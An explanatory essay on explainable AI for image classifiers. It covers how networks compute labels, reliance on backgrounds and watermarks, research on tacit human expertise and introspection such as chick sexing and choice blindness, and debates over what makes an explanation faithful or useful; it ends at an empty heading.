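# Explaining image classifications in terms people understand

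## How an image classifier works and why its answers are hard to explain

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bee", "bus" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training on example pictures, not by a programmer. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, and carmakers use them to interpret images from a car's cameras. People who depend on a classifier often want to know why it gave its answer. Research that tries to supply the reasons is called explainable AI, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the branch that deals with pictures.

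### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels therefore has 1,440,000 numbers, and the classifier has to turn them into one word.

The basic operation is a weighted sum. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, works through one for a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. There are three possible labels: cat, dog and ship. Each label has four weights of its own and a constant. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

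0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The same sum gives 437.9 with the dog weights (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, constant 3.2) and 60.75 with the ship weights (0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3, constant −1.2). Dog has the highest score, so the program returns "dog". The general formula for the scores is Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values, W is a table with one row of weights per label, and b is the list of constants.

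This makes a poor classifier when applied directly to pixels. A row of weights works like a single template, and one template does not fit a class whose members come in several quite different forms. A neural network addresses this problem by putting layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, then applies a simple rule to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without such a rule, the stacked sums would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. The numbers a layer computes for a given picture are called that layer's activations. The class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations rather than of the pixels.

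Suppose the last layer has only three activations, and their values for a photograph of a bee on a flower are 0.9, 0.2 and 3.0. If the bee weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the bee score is 0.9 + 0.1 + 6.0 = 7.0. If the fly weights are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the fly score is about 2.1. The label is "bee", and six of the bee score's seven points come from the third activation. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what the third activation stands for.

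The network does most of its processing before this last step. In *linear probing*, researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a final weighted sum to its activations. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy in this test on ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark for classifiers, which contains labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It lists 88.1% for DINOv3, a network with seven billion weights. A single weighted sum is therefore enough at the end if the activations are good, and classifications are hard to explain mostly because those activations are hard to explain.

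### What classifies images in 2026

Two common designs are the convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights across the picture, and the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly mixes the numbers from each patch with those from the others. They differ little in accuracy. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% on ImageNet for its vision transformer and 85.5% for the best comparable convolutional network.

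Networks differ more in how they are trained. The 25 models in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) cover the main methods. Some learn from labeled photographs and some from photographs paired with text. Others learn from pictures alone, either by filling in hidden patches or by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. A network trained on images and text can classify pictures without further training, because a program can compare the activations for a picture with those for each possible label, such as "a bee", and pick the closest.

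Multimodal models are language models that take images as well as text and answer in sentences. To use one as a classifier, a person gives it the picture and a list of class names, or asks what the picture shows and matches the reply to the nearest class name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared types of classifier on 625 ImageNet classes. EVA-02, whose training used ImageNet's own labels, reached 90% accuracy. SigLIP 2, an image-and-text network, reached 84%, and the multimodal GPT-4o 76%. Part of the gap came from errors in ImageNet's labels. After annotators relabelled the pictures, GPT-4o rose to 82% and EVA-02 stayed at 90%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current multimodal models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.4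 and Gemini-3.5-flash, with harder questions about closely similar categories.

### Why a programmer cannot write the rules, or read them afterwards

A programmer can spell out how to sort a list of numbers, but Krishna tells his students that there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat. All the pixel values change when the camera moves, and they change again with the light. The cat may also be curled up, half hidden behind a cushion or the same colour as the leaves it lies in.

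The University of Central Florida's computer vision course uses rabbits and kittens to teach the older method of image classification. The programmer picks features that tell the animals apart (long ears and two large front teeth for the rabbit, whiskers for the kitten), describes them mathematically, and writes code to detect them. Whiskers, for example, are described as nearly horizontal lines. The method is slow, and the programmer has to start over for each new class. It still works well for barcodes and QR codes, which people designed to be easy to detect. But a kitten's whiskers are nearly horizontal only while it holds its head up, and a programmer who tries to fix the rule soon finds that he never used it to recognise kittens himself. Recognising a kitten is a tacit skill, one that people use reliably without being able to state the rule.

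Training avoids the problem. The programmer collects labeled pictures, starts with random weights, and has the computer adjust the weights step by step until the scores come out right. The resulting weights are a complete set of rules in numerical form, which anyone with access to the network can print out.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one of them and still not be able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the trained network cannot be compressed into a description short enough for people to understand. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games,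 but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list exists for photographs, because recognising cats, balloons and teapots requires many separate facts about the world. Engineers had trouble shrinking ImageNet networks below about 100,000 weights, and people could not understand the smaller networks either. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) uses the theory of algorithms to argue similarly that the full sequence of a network's matrices describes exactly what it computes but is not informative, because an informative description must be much shorter than the thing it describes.

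This argument is about understanding a whole network. It applies less to explaining a single answer, which Wan and colleagues call a local explanation. A doctor looking at one X-ray needs to know only what in that image affected the score, and that may be short enough to explain even if the whole network is not.

### Why it is a bee, and why the model answered "bee"

A person who asks why a picture was labeled "bee" may want a justification of the label, meaning the visible features that make it a picture of a bee, such as four wings and a hairy body. An entomologist can give this without having seen the program. Or the person may want an account of the model, meaning which numbers, computed from which parts of the picture, raised the bee score above the others. Those parts may or may not include the wings.

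*Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) distinguished justifying an image classifier's answer from explaining the model's workings, which the paper calls introspection. For a picture of a western grebe, a water bird, "because it has red eyes" is a justification, while "because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection. (A filter is one of the small sets of weights in a convolutional network.) The paper's system wrote justifications that had to fit both the picture and the class, and they could mention the red eyes whether or not the eyes had contributed to the score.

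*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, credits the distinction to XPLAIN, a program that William Swartout described in 1983. The review also warns that justifications can deceive. Telling users that the country's best physicians contributed to a system may persuade them to adopt it, but it teaches them nothing about where the system fails.

The difference between justifying a label and explaining how the model produced it is clearest when the label is wrong. If a classifier labels a hoverfly "bee", no true justification exists, because the insect is not a bee. There is still an explanation of how the model produced the label, and an engineer needs it to fix the fault. The difference is easier to miss when the label is right. If the picture shows a bee and the bee has four wings, a reader who sees both facts together will tend to assume that the wings produced the label.

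### The right label because of the background

In the earlier example of the bee on the flower, the third of the three activations might be high for any photograph with a flower in it, whether or not there is a bee. In that case, six-sevenths of the bee score comes from the flower, even though the label is correct.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, showed that real classifiers behave this way. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, one of them insects, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. In one of their examples, the network ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph "insect". It gives the same label to the background with the animal removed, but gets the answer wrong when shown the animal alone on black. A justification that mentioned the insect's legs would have accurately described the photograph but misstated why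 ResNet-50 chose the label.

This was not an isolated case. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the objects blanked out or covered. These networks were 40 to 50% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. About 35% of the test pictures needed their background to be classified correctly. The most misleading insect backgrounds led a network to classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

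*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports the same weakness. It uses Waterbirds, a test set in which researchers have pasted land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. In most of the training pictures, the bird matches its background; 1,057 show water birds on water and only 56 show water birds on land. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. When the training set held no mismatched pictures, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination. When Roder and Schweighofer trained on the same birds with their backgrounds swapped at random, overall accuracy reached 95.1%, so the birds had carried enough information to classify most pictures correctly.

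Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, was also tested without any training on these pictures. Its accuracy was 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst combination, even though it was instructed to ignore the background. Some of its errors may come from the birds themselves, since not every water bird looks like one. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of reliance on the background than the ResNet-50 results are.

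In some networks, the problem is largely in the final weighted sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) kept all the earlier layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 unchanged and refitted only the weights that turn activations into class scores. The network then relied less on backgrounds and lost little accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its activations must already have contained information about the object that the original weights gave too little importance. This method requires examples in which the background doesn't match the object. Roder and Schweighofer found that without them, it got only 15.1% right on the worst combination in Waterbirds.

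An accuracy score would not have revealed any of this, because ordinary test pictures have the usual backgrounds. Justifications would not have revealed it either. Only an explanation that is true of the model, which researchers call *faithful*, can reveal it.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

There are two ways to get such an account. One is post-hoc explanation, which works out what led an already trained model to its answer, either from the outside or from its activations. The best-known kind is the heatmap, a picture that marks which parts of the image influenced the output. In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) say a main advantage of heatmaps is that they need no change to the model or its training, which matters when the model already exists and works well. But the explanation is separate from the model, and it can look sensible while being wrong about the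 model.

The alternative is to design the model so that people can follow its steps. A concept bottleneck model first computes scores for properties that people have names for, then computes the label from those scores alone. One such model for skin lesions estimates properties such as red colour and abnormal border before it classifies the lesion as benign or malignant. A doctor can see which property decided the result and can correct a score that is plainly wrong.

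Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use only models built to be interpretable when the stakes are high, and that explaining opaque ones afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The background results give her some support, because a plausible story about an opaque model can hide the fault that somebody needs to find. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) holds that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a model's own workings can mislead some of the people who read them, and engineers sometimes give a simple model features that nobody can interpret. Similarly, a doctor using the skin-lesion model can check the step from "abnormal border" to "malignant", but an ordinary neural network still computes "abnormal border" from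 the pixels, and its weights are as hard to read as any other network's.

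## What people can say about how they recognise things

A doctor who spots a tumour or a birdwatcher who names a distant bird can usually give a reason for the judgment. Many people want classifiers to do the same. Psychologists have found that such human explanations are often incomplete and sometimes false.

### Polanyi's claim

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a face they know from thousands of others but cannot say how they do it.

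Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, sets out two readings of this idea. On the weak reading, the person with the skill cannot state what she knows, but an observer can. For example, a cyclist keeps her balance without knowing any mechanics, and a physicist who studies her can write down the rules her movements follow. On the strong reading, which Malik attributes to Polanyi, nobody can ever put the knowledge into words.

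Researchers may eventually find the missing explanation of a skill if the weak reading is right about it, but if the strong reading is right, every verbal explanation of the skill will leave something out.

Polanyi discussed an apparent counterexample. The police had begun to use collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a suspect's face and so communicate what she knew. Polanyi replied that she still had to match the nose she remembered with one in the collection, and could not say how she did that. This reply makes the strong reading very hard to refute, because any rule depends on somebody recognising the things its words refer to. But a rule can still be useful, as a study of poultry workers shows.

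### The chick sexers

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, since males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Visible differences, such as the rooster's comb, appear only about a month later. In the 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell the sexes apart right after hatching. The sexer gently squeezes open the chick's vent and looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals look at each chick for about half a second and sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy.

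Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what professional chick sexers see. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 pictures, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that this was the difference.

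They put the rule on a single sheet of instructions, explaining where to find the bead and that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing first sorted the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. One group then spent about a minute reading the sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order. The other group sorted them again without help. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, also sorted the pictures.

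| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score if each type appeared as often as it does in a flock |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who received no sheet dropped from 59.0% to 54.1% on their second try, so the improvement among those who read it did not come from practice. Everyone who read the sheet was at Santa Cruz and everyone else was at Buffalo, which is a weaker design than random assignment. Still, a difference between the two universities is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 23 points within a few minutes.

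The pictures were unusually hard, so the novices' higher score does not mean that they had become better chick sexers than the professionals. T. H. Canfield had published the pictures in the early 1940s to illustrate rare and difficult types. Only two of the nine male pictures show the types that made up 64% of the males in his sample of 10,000 chicks, and the professionals never got those two wrong. When the pictures are weighted by how common each type is, the professionals' score rises about halfway to their accuracy at work.

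Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rest comes from working with still pictures. A sexer with a live chick can press a little harder or softer and watch the bead change shape. In one picture of a female, the angle makes a hollow bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called that chick male. None of them had seen pictures of chicks' genitals before. The novices had not learned how to hold a chick or open its vent, so they could not have done the professionals' job.

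The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the sheet described what professionals look at. For each picture, Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got it right, then correlated those shares across the 18 pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups' scores rose and fell together perfectly from picture to picture, and 0 would mean no such relation. Between novices and professionals, the correlation was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards. The novices' scores after instruction were more closely correlated with the professionals' scores than with their own from a minute earlier, for which the correlation was .63. The instructed novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals, as one would expect if both groups were judging the shape of the bead.

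Professionals probably use more than the shape of the bead. They told Biederman and Shiffrar that they also matched chicks to remembered "types", and one of them counted 45 types for each sex. They needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but more than three years to reach their best, and they spent much of that time learning the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers rely on this memory when the bead's shape is unclear. If so, professionals know a good deal about unusual chicks that isn't on the sheet.

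For the common types, though, the weak reading fits well. Carlson could point to the right place, and two observers supplied the rule. Some sexers had already come close to stating it themselves by describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". According to Malik, the philosopher Thomas Nagel would count an unspoken rule as a person's knowledge only if that person could, in principle, be made aware of it. Carlson's agreement with the sketch meets that condition.

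The sheet does not explain how to recognise roundness, as Polanyi could still point out, but nearly everyone can do that already. The sheet worked because it replaced a judgment that takes months to learn with one its readers could already make. Explaining a classifier in terms such as "abnormal border" depends on the same replacement, and it will help only people who can already see what the term refers to.

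### How experts come to use cues they cannot report

In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey doubts that chick sexers are unusual in being unable to say how they do it, since ordinary people cannot say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. The puzzle is why everybody learns to recognise tigers without effort, while hardly anybody learns to sex chicks without a teacher.

Horsey's answer is that learning to recognise things depends on attention. People pick up regularities in what they see without noticing that they are learning, but experiments suggest that they do so only for things they attend to. Faces and animals attract attention naturally, but a teacher has to direct the learner's attention to a bump the size of a pinhead, much as somebody might train a doctor to see a new sign in a scan.

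On this account, the stated rule teaches the learner where to look, and she learns the rest automatically by examining thousands of chicks. She ends up using cues that nobody taught her and that she cannot report. Horsey quotes a sexer's colleague who said of one bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." The British armed forces faced a similar difficulty in 1940, when they needed people who could identify aircraft. Some enthusiasts were very good at it but did not know how they had learned, so the training centres had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

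Horsey also argues that experts respond to separate features even when they feel they are responding to the whole. Birdwatchers call a bird's overall look its "jizz", and the best can name a bird from it when they are too far away to make out any detail. His evidence that this feeling is misleading comes from reading, where fluent readers feel they take in whole words at a glance. When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes, evidently because they had turned the letters into sounds without being aware of it.

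This is an argument by analogy, and it doesn't identify the features birdwatchers use. But it shows that people can be wrong about a basic step in how they recognise something, so "I just see it" is poor evidence that there is no rule to find.

### When people explain their own judgments

Experts who cannot report their cues will still answer when asked how they knew. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. They proposed that people instead infer a plausible cause for the response, much as an onlooker would.

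In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when the researchers asked directly.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common conclusion that this study shows introspection is untrustworthy. It argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed softer without knowing that its position had made it seem so. Her report would be true but a bad guide to what caused her choice, and an engineer wants to know what causes a classifier's choices.

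The stocking study concerned a preference between identical objects. Eyewitness studies are closer to recognising a bird or a tumour, because witnesses have to recognise a face. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while others did an unrelated task. Later, 38% of those who had described him picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of the others. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

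In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the work and found that the effect depends on timing. In 31 laboratories, people described the face straight after the video and saw the photographs about 20 minutes later. Describing the face lowered their accuracy by only 4 percentage points. In 22 laboratories, people waited first and described the face just before seeing the photographs, as in the original experiment, and describing it lowered their accuracy by 16 points. The effect is real, though smaller than the first study suggested. Because the robber was always among the photographs, the results do not show whether describing him made people worse at recognising him or just more reluctant to choose anyone.

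Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They contributed a method called choice blindness. In its first use, published in 2005, 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three pairs he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

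When Johansson and colleagues swapped the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected, people noticed at the time in only 13% of trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. A sincere, fluent and specific reason may therefore be false, and a listener usually cannot tell from the wording.

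These were again judgments of taste. Someone who misremembers which of two strangers she preferred might still give accurate reasons for calling a bird a heron. In later studies, people who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had defended choosing, so their reasons predicted the new choice even though they were false about the earlier one.

### The double-standard argument

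Some people conclude from such findings that it is unfair to demand explanations from machines. Applied to image classifiers, their argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot accurately explain how they recognise things.
2. We rely on their recognition anyway, and we are right to do so.
3. If we accept this in people, we have no good reason to ask more of machines.
4. So we should not ask image classifiers for better explanations than people can give.

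Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 interview with the magazine *Wired* that people have no idea how they do most of the things they do, and that anyone who asks them to explain a hiring decision is forcing them to make up a story. He added that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. He thought it would be "a complete disaster" for regulators to insist on explanations from AI systems, and wanted them to judge the systems by their performance.

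In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue at length that explanations of algorithmic decisions should stay at the level people use to explain their own. When a judge explains a sentence, she cites beliefs and aims, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that some proposed regulations demand more detail than is necessary or helpful. They are less radical than Hinton, because they support a right to an explanation. They suggest, for example, that a program could show people which factors counted most in its decision.

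The public seems to apply a double standard. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers' explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions (Young, 2022). That may explain the double standard, but there could also be good reasons for it.

### Objections to the argument

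People can explain some of how they recognise things. Carlson could not have written the instruction sheet alone, but he could point to the bead, and other chick sexers had words for its shape. That was enough for two psychologists to find a rule that worked. An expert's partial explanation can be very useful even if it leaves out most of what she does.

Reasons can also be useful even if they do not accurately describe how a judgment was made. If a radiologist says that she called a lump malignant because of its ragged edge, her colleagues can hold her to that reason. If she calls the next ragged lump benign, they will ask her why, and she may change her mind or refine the rule. Explanations that a separate program writes for a finished classifier do not have this use, because they do not affect how the classifier treats the next picture.

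People rely on skills that nobody can explain, but they usually check the results. Hatcheries kept records of each chick sexer's accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. If sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to find out its sex. Birdwatchers generally want something more objective to back up an identification by jizz. Horsey describes a large crowd that gathered to see a mysterious wading bird, which turned out to belong to a very common species but had lost its tail.

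A record of good performance is reassuring only if future cases resemble past ones, so these checks give limited support to Hinton's view that performance is what matters. A chick sexer handles the same kind of bird under the same bright lamp every day, but an image classifier may be moved to a hospital with different scanners or given a picture of an insect that isn't on a leaf. The experiments on backgrounds described earlier showed that a network can do well on ordinary pictures by relying on cues that stop working when the setting changes.

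Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from machines. Human thought may be hidden, but it evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so people have a fair idea of how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so their hidden processes could produce errors that no person would make. Hill's main examples are large-scale failures, such as a system that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions, or one that discriminates in ways nobody has thought to look for.

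The objection also applies to ordinary cases. Someone who can recognise an insect on a leaf can also recognise it on black paper, and nobody needs to test this before trusting her, whereas a network has to be tested. Hill accepts that his objection would lose its force if AI systems became as uniform and predictable as people. Zerilli and colleagues concede that stricter standards for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

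Networks are also easier to examine than brains, which is another reason to ask more of them. An engineer can read every weight in a network, remove the flower from a picture of a bee, and run the network again as many times as she likes. She cannot do this with a radiologist, who will remember the earlier picture and may refuse to keep repeating the test. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is valuable, so when it takes little effort to provide, their view gives a reason to want more of it from a machine than a person could offer.

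The proposal to name the most important factors works better for some programs than for others. A program that sets car insurance prices starts from facts such as the driver's age and how often he drives at night, so a list of the factors that raised his price reads much like the reasons a human insurer would give. An image classifier starts from pixels, and a person would not give a list of influential pixels as reasons. To give reasons people would recognise, someone first has to find out what the network computes from those pixels.

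In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that it was fruitless to insist on explicit rules for tasks such as recognising faces, which people do without being able to explain how. But he thinks AI researchers have wrongly carried this lesson over to tasks where people do have explicit knowledge. His example is a program that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple.

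Tasks can move from one kind to the other. Chick sexing was a mystery for centuries, but a single sheet of instructions now explains much of it. Many tasks also belong partly to both kinds. Kambhampati mentions a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. A dermatologist may be unable to say exactly how she recognises a melanoma, but she knows that ink is not a sign of one. She could still be wrong about whether ink has ever influenced her own judgment, as the shoppers were wrong about the influence of the stockings' position. But she can say that ink should not matter, and she can use that knowledge to check a classifier if somebody can show her what it responded to.

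## What makes an explanation good

Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "bee" and a biologist asks why. The explanation she gets might be accurate but too hard for her to follow, or it might be clear but have nothing to do with how the network works. Researchers have separate terms for the merits an explanation can have, and much confusion comes from testing for one merit and claiming another.

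### Six merits

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to a person. "The flower raised the bee score" may be faithful even though it sounds like a mistake. "It has four wings and a hairy body" is plausible because it fits what people know about bees, and it would be just as plausible if the network had ignored the wings.

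An explanation is understandable if a person can take it in, which requires familiar terms and few enough parts to keep in mind. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output, measured with and without the explanation. An explanation can be understandable without improving simulatability. For example, the sentence "texture matters more than outline" is easy to understand, but few people could use it to predict a label.

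An explanation is useful for a decision, such as whether to order a biopsy or retrain a network, if it helps somebody choose better. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, describes two ways this can happen. An explanation can directly supply information about what the person is deciding on, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. It can also indirectly help her get more out of the information she already has, for example by listing important features. A doctor might therefore do better with "70% likely to be right" than with a picture of where the network responded. Researchers often don't count such figures as explainable AI, which the post describes as ironic.

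Acceptance is a person's judgement that an explanation is satisfactory, shown by a rating, a choice or a changed decision. People usually accept explanations they find plausible, but a doctor can reject a plausible explanation as too vague to act on. Developers can train a system on people's approval, which makes its explanations more acceptable but not necessarily more faithful.

### Cases that pull them apart

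A complete list of a network's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, and a computer can use it to predict every output. But as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, people who read the weights cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the weights would not let them understand the network's individual decisions either.

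The entomologist who mentions four wings and a hairy body has the opposite problem. Her account is clear, plausible and correct about the insect, but she gave it without looking inside the model. It might happen to be true of the model as well. In that case it is faithful, because faithfulness depends only on whether the account matches the network, but nobody has grounds for believing so until somebody covers the wings and checks whether the score falls. (Designers can also make an expert's rules true of a model by building them in, as some have done for pictures of bees.)

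A true explanation may also name something that nobody can see. Imagine that one hospital's scanner makes every tenth pixel brighter by one level out of 255, and that most of the pneumonia patients in the training set went to that hospital. A network could learn to use the pattern. An engineer told about it could remove the pattern and retrain the network, but a doctor looking at the scan could not see it and might reasonably doubt that it was there.

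In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a real classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because of a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. Nobody noticed the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection. A watermark is visible, so anyone can check for it once somebody has pointed it out.

The last case is a satisfying story that is false. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "carnivore". An explanation method reports that the network detected the concept "whiskers". The viewer can see whiskers in the photograph and naturally concludes that the network responded to them. But the network may have mistaken blades of long grass for whiskers, in which case it will make the same mistake on a picture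 of grass with no cat. The viewer's conclusion would then be false, even though the method reported nothing false.

An explanation can be faithful, plausible and easy to understand but still useless. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion and wanted help with the diagnosis or with what to do next, which the heatmap doesn't provide.

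### Does a good explanation have to be true of the model?

Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that every explanation expresses a rule, and that the explanation is well founded if somebody can locate that rule inside the system. The system then has tacit knowledge of the rule, in the same sense that, according to the linguist Noam Chomsky, speakers know a grammar they cannot state. LIME, by contrast, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Lam argues that methods like this have only statistical support. Lam prefers the work of researchers such as Chris Olah, who study the components of a network and try to work out what each one does.

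An example from Budding shows why location matters. A network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits a rule based on ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and fits a rule based on pupils (slit for cats, round for dogs) equally well. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule describes its behaviour, but not how it works inside, because two networks can behave alike while working quite differently.

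Budding uses three conditions from the philosopher Martin Davies to decide whether a network has tacit knowledge of a rule. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, one internal mechanism must handle all the cases that share a meaning, and those inputs must have something in common that activates the mechanism. An experimenter can test for a shared mechanism by altering it. If the outputs change for every case of that kind, they share the mechanism. If the network has memorised its examples one by one, only one output will change.

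Budding notes that Lam does not show that neural networks can have such knowledge. Davies himself thought they could not, because a network represents the same thing by slightly different activations in different contexts. Budding replies that similar activations are enough if they lead to the same processing. Her main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited one fact in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edit also affected the model's responses to related prompts, and it produced text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns language models rather than image classifiers.

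Lam's account works well for the entomologist's rule, which doesn't explain the model until somebody finds it there. It works less well for the whiskers case. An engineer could find the right component, show by altering it that it controls the label, and still wrongly call it a whisker detector because she never tested it on grass. She has to describe the rule correctly as well as locate it. In the scanner case, the model does contain the rule, but finding it doesn't help the doctor. The account is best read as a demanding standard of faithfulness that leaves open what else makes an explanation good.

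#### Causes and reasons

Even if engineers do find a rule connecting ragged edges with the label "malignant", researchers disagree about whether the ragged edge is the model's reason for the label. Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose giving human supervisors reason explanations, and Zerilli, whose defence of human-style explanations came up earlier, also holds that explainable AI can provide them. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it cannot, on either of the two main philosophical views of what a reason explanation is.

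On one view, reasons are mental states that cause or dispose someone to act. A dermatologist's reason for a diagnosis includes her belief that ragged edges count in favour of it, and Graff sees no clear way for a network's internal states to amount to such an attitude. On the other view, a reason explanation presents a decision favourably from the decision-maker's own standpoint. The explainer must then be able to say accurately why the decision-maker thought the choice was right, and must assume that she has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff denies that opaque models, or the methods for explaining them, meet these requirements.

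A dermatologist can say why a ragged edge should matter, perhaps because of how tumours grow, but the only answer for the network is that training set the weights that way. Graff therefore recommends treating the outputs of explainable AI as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the model too heavily.

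In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that explainable AI can supply publicly available reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. This sounds contrary to Graff's claim, but they could both be right. A scientist who learns that the ragged edge raised the score can use this causal fact as one of her own reasons for the diagnosis, without attributing any reasons to the network.

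#### Useful falsehoods

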